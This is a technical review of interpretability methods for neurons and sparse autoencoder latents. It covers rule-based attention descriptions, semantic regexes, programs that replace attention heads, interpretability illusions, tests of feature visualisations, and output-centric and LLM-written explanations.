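N2G cannot express rules in which the distance between two words varies or a word suppresses the activation. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used rules that allow both. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small and derived the rules from the weights of the model and the SAEs. They used passages only to select among the rules.

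An attention head builds its output at token *t* from a weighted average of earlier tokens (including *t* itself). The activation of an output latent is therefore

$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token *i* receives and $v_i$ measures how much its content raises or lowers the latent. The shares add up to one. Two scores describe which inputs matter. The value score of an input latent *k* is its contribution to $v_i$, and the attention score of a pair *q* and *k* measures how strongly *q* at the current token directs attention to *k* at an earlier one.

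If both scores are positive, they give a skip-gram rule, which predicts that the output latent is active at *q* whenever *k* occurred earlier, at any distance. One latent in the first layer responds to "then" after an earlier "If", and a single pair accounts for most of its behavior. Describing another latent, which responds to text about cars, takes a longer list of pairs that match earlier words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with later words such as "cruise" and "seat".

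For each output latent, the method pairs each of the 100 input latents that have the highest value scores with the 100 latents that direct the most attention to it. It then selects a small number of these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by using gradients to estimate how much each pair contributes on sample passages. Selecting with gradients gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision.

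Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 latents from each head and concluded that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the latents well. In higher layers, the rules' F1 scores were lower and the latents needed more rules. However, a hundred rules are a lot for a person to read. The rules also refer to SAE latents of the input, which correspond closely to individual tokens in the first layer but need their own explanations in later layers.

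The scores are not comparable with N2G's, because this test contained equal numbers of strongly activating passages and passages with no activation, whereas N2G was tested on text in which activations were rare. On a balanced set, a rule that always predicts activation has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The researchers acknowledge that their test favours recall, since a random passage without activation seldom resembles one that activates the latent.

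Absence rules show how attention can suppress a latent. One latent usually activates on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but its activation drops if "twitter" appears in the text. "Twitter" attracts more attention than "://" and has a slightly negative value score. Suppose "://" has an attention weight of 6 before normalisation and all the other tokens together have 4, so "://" gets 60% of the attention. Adding "twitter" with a weight of 8 reduces the share for "://" to 6/18, or 33%, and a second "twitter" reduces it to 6/26, or 23%.

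The researchers checked this in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a suppressing token at the start of passages that activated a latent. Each added copy lowered the average activation further. Someone reading only the passages that activate the latent most would probably miss such a rule, because those passages don't contain the suppressing token.

The paper is less clear about how common absence rules are. In different places it says that over a fourth, over a third and a majority of latents have a suppressing token. It also reports that the share grows in higher layers. These figures are calculated from the weights alone, using only the strongest pair of inputs for each latent. In real text, 5% to 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained the suppressing token. A graph that ignored absence rules would therefore be wrong on some ordinary passages,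 but not on most.

Friedman and colleagues also found a few latents that depend on how often a word occurs. One activates more strongly when "games" appears several times. They describe these counting rules through examples and do not measure how well they predict activations.

### Rules with categories of words

Another limitation of N2G is that it matches exact tokens, so a graph has to list every animal or every colour separately. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a pattern language that can refer to whole categories. Its name comes from regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search for text. The language has three basic elements:

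| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | All forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Words from a category | "red", "blue" |

Patterns can place these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or require a context. A description of the traffic-light neuron in the introduction could be a field for colours within the context of traffic:

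```
@{:context traffic:}([:field color:])
```

GPT-4o-mini wrote these patterns for SAE latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B after reading the top ten examples for each. On several measures, the patterns were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary sentences. A statistical test confirmed that they were at most 5% worse on one measure for every set of latents, but confirmed this on two other measures for only one set each. The patterns had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that write sentences. When GPT-4o-mini described the same latent from different examples, it wrote the same pattern 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for sentences. This makes it easier for a program to find duplicates, as N2G does by comparing graphs.

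The patterns became longer and more abstract in later layers, with more fields and fewer lexemes. This is consistent with N2G's difficulties in those layers, since a category can contain far more words than appear in ten passages.

In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a description of a latent, written as either a pattern or a sentence. They then wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one similar phrase that should not. For 9 of 12 latents, participants separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with patterns as with sentences. Boggust and colleagues had chosen latents for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study tested how well people understood a correct description. The patterns were sometimes too brief. One latent responds to days of the week within full sentences, but its pattern mentioned only the days, and many participants wrote a single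 word such as "Monday", which barely activated it.

Categories also make the rules harder to apply. A simple program can check whether a text contains "for example", but deciding whether a word belongs to the field of musicians takes judgement, so these tests used GPT-4o-mini. The patterns therefore lose much of N2G's advantage in speed and compute. Polysemantic units also remain a problem. Some descriptions of latents with many unrelated triggers became long lists of alternatives with no clear theme.

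### Programs that replace attention heads

A Python program can express all of these rules and also runs without a language model. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write programs that reproduce the attention patterns of heads in four models. Each program reads a text and predicts how much attention each token gives to the others, so it explains where information comes from, not what activates a neuron. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates for about $150, and the researchers kept one for each of the 1,664 heads.

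They scored a program by intersection over union (IoU), which compares its predicted attention weights $\hat{A}$ with the real ones, *A*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a token divides its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among three tokens and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. The mean IoU of the best program for each head was 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in Llama-3B, all on simple children's stories. If the predicted weights also add up to one for each token, an IoU of 0.69 means the program puts roughly 82% of the attention in the right place.

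The best program for nearly every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama was one that Claude had written for a different head. A head's own program scored on average 0.15 lower than the best one in GPT-2 and 0.39 lower in TinyLlama. Many heads evidently share a general pattern. In GPT-2, a substantial fraction attend mainly to the first token of the text, which is easy to write as a rule.

Because the programs are executable, Hayes and colleagues could substitute them for the models' real attention patterns, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. For comparison, they also tried deleting the same heads and inserting programs of the wrong type. With the wrong programs, perplexity had risen by more than 1,000% once 5% to 10% of the heads were replaced, so the details of the pattern matter.

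Replacing heads with programs did not always work better than deleting them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs increased perplexity less than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods did equally well until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted, probably because many of the heads that were easiest to reproduce contributed little. On question-answering tests, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads caused no significant loss, but deletion gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads were deleted in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama.

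## What top-activating texts and n-gram rules leave out

EPO and N2G both describe a neuron by the text that activates it most. Such a description can be accurate and still misrepresent the neuron's ordinary activity, do little to help a person predict its activation on new text, or omit its effect on the model's output. Evidence exists for all three problems, though some of it comes from image models and some from explanations written by language models.

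### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the vector that BERT's final layer produces for the opening token. They treated each coordinate as a neuron, so each neuron has one activation per sentence. They read the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in several corpora. Within each corpus, these sentences had a clear theme, but the theme changed between corpora, so the neuron seemed to have three different meanings.

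To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the control sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

Directions that combine many neurons produced the same illusion. A clear theme among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme, because the top examples for a randomly chosen direction can also share a theme.

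Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to corpora, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The top passages for the traffic-light neuron might all be about traffic in text from a news site, and about putting greens in text from a sports site. The geometry of BERT's embedding space also contributes. If sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, the sentences farthest in any direction will often be close to one another and so share a theme.

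A more varied corpus may help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and studied neurons that make a particular next token more likely. The paper argues that these neurons should behave more consistently than those in BERT. It also reports that each set of top passages came from at least two of the Pile's collections, but two collections may not add much variety, since both could consist of ordinary prose. The paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

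The token detectors that Voita and colleagues found are a clearer exception, because they respond to the same few tokens in a mix of several kinds of text, but very few neurons are this simple.

### How far synthesised text avoids the illusion

Searching for text that activates a neuron avoids part of the problem, because the search is not limited to the sentences in a corpus. EPO found "exmaple" and "ejemplo" without a corpus that contained them. But the search still depends partly on a corpus, because the fluency penalty uses a language model trained on one. A model trained on computer code would steer the search towards different texts from a model trained on novels.

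A search also has the problem of geometry. The related texts on an EPO frontier can share a theme that isn't needed to activate the neuron, and two runs from different starting texts may end on different themes, just as two corpora gave different themes for neuron 221. Thompson and colleagues also found texts that aligned strongly with random directions, so a successful search does not show that the neuron or direction has a meaning. Searching for peak activation also reveals little about weaker activity, such as the unrelated texts that activate the "example" neuron moderately.

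N2G is more exposed to the illusion than EPO, because it starts from corpus passages and changes only a few words in them. Its accuracy scores would not reveal the problem, because Foote and colleagues built and tested each graph on passages from the same corpus. A graph that captured only the theme of that corpus could still score well. OpenAI's improved N2G draws examples at random from all those that activate a latent, which adds weaker activations but still uses only one corpus. A stricter test would build the graph from one corpus and measure its precision and recall on another.

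### Predicting activations from synthesised images

An explanation should help people predict how a unit will respond to inputs they have not seen. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. They studied feature maps, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image.

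In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly. The references were either all photographs or all images synthesised with the method of Olah and colleagues. The participant then saw two new photographs, one with very high and one with very low activation, and tried to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

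| Reference images | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 23 participants | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, 23 participants | about 65% | 73% |

Participants with no reference images performed close to chance. Synthesised images helped, but photographs helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

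Lucky guesses make the scores look closer than they are. If participants knew the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

An accuracy of 82% then means that they knew the answer in 64% of the trials, and an accuracy of 92% means that they knew it in 84%. With a single reference image, they knew the answer in about 30% and 46% of the trials.

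Experts and lay people did about equally well, with no significant difference between them. Participants also did not do significantly better on feature maps that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones. The second result is reassuring because researchers often select published examples by hand.

The task favoured photographs in one respect, because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. They also tried to make the task as easy as possible by taking the new images from the two extremes of the activation range. Participants would probably have done worse on two photographs with similar activations. This is a serious limitation, because much of a unit's ordinary activity lies between the extremes.

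### Visualisations unrelated to normal behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network circuit to show that a unit's synthesised image can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

The circuit combines a unit *F* that responds to feathers, a unit *D* that responds to donuts, and a classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images. With a large constant *k*, the new unit's activation is

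$$A = \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E)) + \max(0,\; D - kE)$$

On a photograph, *E* is 1, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *F*. In a search for the unit's preferred image, *E* stays 0 from the random starting noise to the finished image, so *A* equals *D*. The search therefore produces a donut for a unit that, on photographs, responds only to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of the circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, which let them give each unit the image of a different unit. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The loss came from errors by the classifier, which was right 99.49% of the time.

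Their other method needs no classifier. They added components that become active only when a unit's activation exceeds what photographs produce. The search for a synthesised image routinely reaches such activations, so the added components determine the image. In another network, this gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same synthesised image without changing the network's accuracy.

These networks had been deliberately modified, so the researchers also tested an unmodified Inception V1. For each class, they compared the activations that photographs and synthesised images produced in every layer. They scaled the similarities so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthesised images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so the activations for an image synthesised for "cat"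 were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

With synthesised images, participants in the earlier experiments predicted responses to photographs well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones is therefore too strong as a claim about their usefulness. But the check shows that a search can reach the same unit by a different route through the network, so it is risky to infer from a synthesised image how earlier layers compute an activation.

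### What the highest and lowest points can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. Suppose that a person knows the input with the highest activation, the input with the lowest, and both activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Guessing the midpoint for every other input is never wrong by more than half the range. No other method of prediction $\hat{f}$ can guarantee a smaller error, because some function *f* with the same two extremes always satisfies

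$$\max_x |f(x) - \hat{f}(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The traffic-light neuron illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose its highest activation is 11, on "light amber greenlight green", its lowest is 0, on some other string, and its activation on passages about golf is close to 0. Another neuron could have the same two extremes but an activation close to 11 on the golf passages. Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell the two neurons apart, so any prediction for golf will be off by at least about 5.5 for one of them.

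For neural networks in general, knowing the extremes doesn't guarantee that we can tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. It can be enough if we know more about the function, such as that it changes slowly with the input at a known rate.

Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did a task much like this one, and the synthesised images helped them choose correctly in most trials. Real units are evidently more regular than the worst cases in the proof. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but synthesised inputs can still provide useful evidence, and the theorem applies just as much to the strongest photographs or passages. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples.

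### Why the image results apply only partly to text

The argument about extremes applies to text almost unchanged, because two points reveal little about a function whether its input is an image or text. EPO provides somewhat more than two points, since a frontier contains several texts, some of which differ in only one word. N2G avoids this objection because it predicts an activation for every token.

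The fooling circuit would be easy to reproduce for gibberish text, which a classifier could recognise by its high cross-entropy. Fluent synthesised text would be harder to separate from ordinary text. Kervadec and colleagues found that machine-generated and human-written prompts produce different activation patterns, which resembles the result of the check on Inception V1. But those prompts did not come from a search with a strong fluency penalty, so the finding may not apply to EPO's more fluent texts.

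It is less clear whether natural examples have the same advantage for text. A synthesised image can be an unfamiliar mixture of textures, but even garbled text consists of real tokens, and a reader can recognise "motocycles" at once. However, a reader may not know which of twelve unrelated tokens matters. The human ratings in ADAPT do not settle this, because the raters judged whether a text showed a pattern they already knew. A closer equivalent of Borowski and colleagues' experiment would give one group EPO texts and another group corpus passages, then ask both which of two new passages activates the neuron more.

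### What a neuron does to the output

Someone who could predict a neuron's activation perfectly might still not know its effect on the model. A latent in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B activates on words for events, such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post, the tokens most associated with its output are "week", "day", "year" and similar words. The latent seems to make a time word more likely after an event, as in "election year". Neither the words that activate it nor the output tokens would suggest this on their own.

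In the paper behind the post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared three ways to describe a unit. MaxAct gives a language model the passages that activate the unit most. VocabProj instead uses the direction **v** that the unit adds to the model's internal vector, and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

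$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into scores for the next token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step before it. A language model then writes the description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange sets the unit's activation to a high value while the model processes 32 short passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, while MaxAct runs the model over a large corpus.

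The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's peak activation per sentence was higher on average for the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model generated text, and did the same with two random units. A language model then had to pick out the text that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

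The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The last column shows the results when a language model received the material from all three methods at once.

| Units | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B latents, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
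| Gemma-2 2B latents, MLP layers | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B latents, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct neurons, MLP layers | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

The gap is clearest for the neurons in the last row. Descriptions based on their top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time but the output test only 36.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Even VocabProj reached only 45.8% on the output test. These output scores may be low partly because a single MLP neuron changes the residual stream only a little, so amplifying it may not change the text recognisably.

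Combining the methods helped most for Gemma's latents, where the combined description did better than each method alone on both tests. The paper says that such combinations consistently outperform single methods, but the table has exceptions. For Llama's neurons, VocabProj alone did better than the combined description on the output test. Joining the three finished descriptions, instead of their raw material, raised the output score for these neurons to 44.6%, which was still no better than VocabProj.

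The input scores cannot be compared between latents and neurons. A latent is often off for all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure, so a score of 30% does not mean the descriptions were worse than random ones. Neurons in Llama are rarely exactly zero, so even a meaningless description should pass about half the time. The test also ignores the size of the difference, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a simple pass or fail may oversimplify a unit's behaviour.

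They also read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma latents, choosing latents for which both descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For another 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as elections and years. For a further 23%, the output tokens suggested a broader concept than the examples did. The remaining 13% had descriptions with no clear connection.

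Information about a unit's outputs can also help find activating inputs that were missed. When the researchers used output tokens to activate latents that had seemed dead, 73% of the successful cases needed only a single token after the start-of-text marker. But output-based methods describe units using vocabulary tokens, so they struggle with units that have no natural description in words, such as those that respond to position.

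### Explanations written by a language model

The usual alternative to a synthesised text or a graph is the method of OpenAI's Bills and colleagues, in which GPT-4 writes a summary of the top examples and then predicts activations from it. Their main score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The sentence about the traffic light shows how this works, with invented predictions from two summaries:

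| | The | light | turned | green | again | . | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | n/a |
| Predictions from "colours of traffic lights" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predictions from "words about traffic" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

The second summary is much too broad but still scores fairly high, because it correctly predicts the peak at "green". It would do worse on a sentence such as "The light was off", where it predicts an activation that never occurs. A test made up mostly of top passages contains few such sentences, which helps explain the bias towards broad summaries that OpenAI later tried to avoid with N2G. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports that automated scores rarely show statistically significant differences between SAE designs, which makes them a weak basis for choosing one.

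Even with this advantage, few summaries scored well, and OpenAI said that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. OpenAI could improve the scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and then revise the explanation using the neuron's real activations on them. Synthesised texts could serve the same purpose, since a text that strongly activates a neuron but does not fit the summary is a counterexample.

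*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, added a causal test to the strict test of inputs. It treats the summary as a claim that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. One can test this by copying the neuron's activation from a sentence about a green light into a run of the model on a sentence about a red one. If the neuron represents the colour of the light, the model's continuation should change to match. The summaries given the highest confidence by GPT-4's method had little or no causal efficacy.

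This result weakens the claim that single neurons represent the concepts more than it weakens the claim that they respond to them. A neuron could reliably activate on traffic lights, but changing it alone could have no visible effect because many others carry the same information. Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is a good medium for explanations and whether the neuron is the right unit to explain. An n-gram graph is more precise than a sentence, but it would not do any better on a causal test if the neuron has little effect.

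Summaries of latents fail in similar ways. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia describes a latent as responding to instructions for web development. Texts written to fit this description did not activate the latent at all, because it responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another latent had a description about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper's own trained explainer identified both patterns. These two cases were chosen to show the explainer's strengths, but they also show that a wrong summary can look plausible until someone tests it on new text.

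Newer systems combine several kinds of evidence. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates latents in Gemma-2-2B with tools that let it compare strong and weak activations, amplify a latent and see which tokens it promotes. It can also score an explanation and revise it before finishing.

### Scoring without an explanation

A low score for a summary has at least two possible causes. The unit may have no simple pattern, or it may have one that the language model failed to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, try to separate these causes by measuring how interpretable latents are without first describing them in words. They compare their scores with human evaluations on similar tasks.

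A test of this kind could show a language model four passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and ask it to find the odd one out. If it succeeds repeatedly, the four passages must have something in common, even if nobody has described it. This compares SAEs more fairly because the result does not depend on how well a model writes explanations.

An odd-one-out test would not replace an explanation for someone who wants to know what a particular latent responds to. It could also be subject to the BERT illusion. Annotators found themes in the top sentences for random directions, so a random direction might do well on the test too. Drawing passages from several corpora and from the whole range of activations would make the test harder to pass by accident.

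Measures of interpretability can disagree, so it matters whether they agree with people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard measures for SAEs on image models did not correlate with each other. A caption-based score that the paper adapted from language models did match people's judgements in a user study. This gives some support to explanation-based scores, though for images rather than text.

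### Applying gradients to the label

Gradients can also write the explanation instead of the text. One experimental method represents a candidate label as a set of weights over the vocabulary, like the softmax weights in the early searches for text. A language model answers, for each token in a dataset, whether the token is an example of the label. The method compares the answers with the real activations, and gradient descent adjusts the weights **p** to reduce a total loss:

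$$L(\mathbf{p}) = \text{prediction error} + \alpha\, H(\mathbf{p}) + \beta\, D(\mathbf{p})$$

The entropy *H* is high when the weights are spread over many tokens, so the second term pushes the search towards a single word. Lowering the temperature has the same effect in the Gumbel-softmax. *D* penalises labels that would be unnatural in the question, and α and β set the importance of the two penalties.

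This search has to account for tokens that do not activate the unit as well as those that do, so its result is a claim about the whole dataset, not just the text that activates the unit most strongly. It also relies on a language model to judge hypotheses but doesn't need it to think of the right one.

The researchers tested the method on artificial features, such as one with a value of 1 on words for animals and 0 on everything else. The method produced the labels "animal", "number" and the Chinese word for "Chinese". For a feature that covered only mammals, it produced "mamm" when the dataset contained equal numbers of mammals and other animals, but "animal" with natural text, which contained too few other animals to count much against the broader label.

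The researchers stopped developing the method because it performed less well than they had hoped. Each label is only one token long, so it cannot describe a phrase or the several patterns of a polysemantic neuron. The search also needs manual tuning and a lot of computation, and it can find only labels that the language model can apply. For a feature that marked palindromes, the search returned the token "a", because the model could not reliably recognise palindromes even with the correct label.
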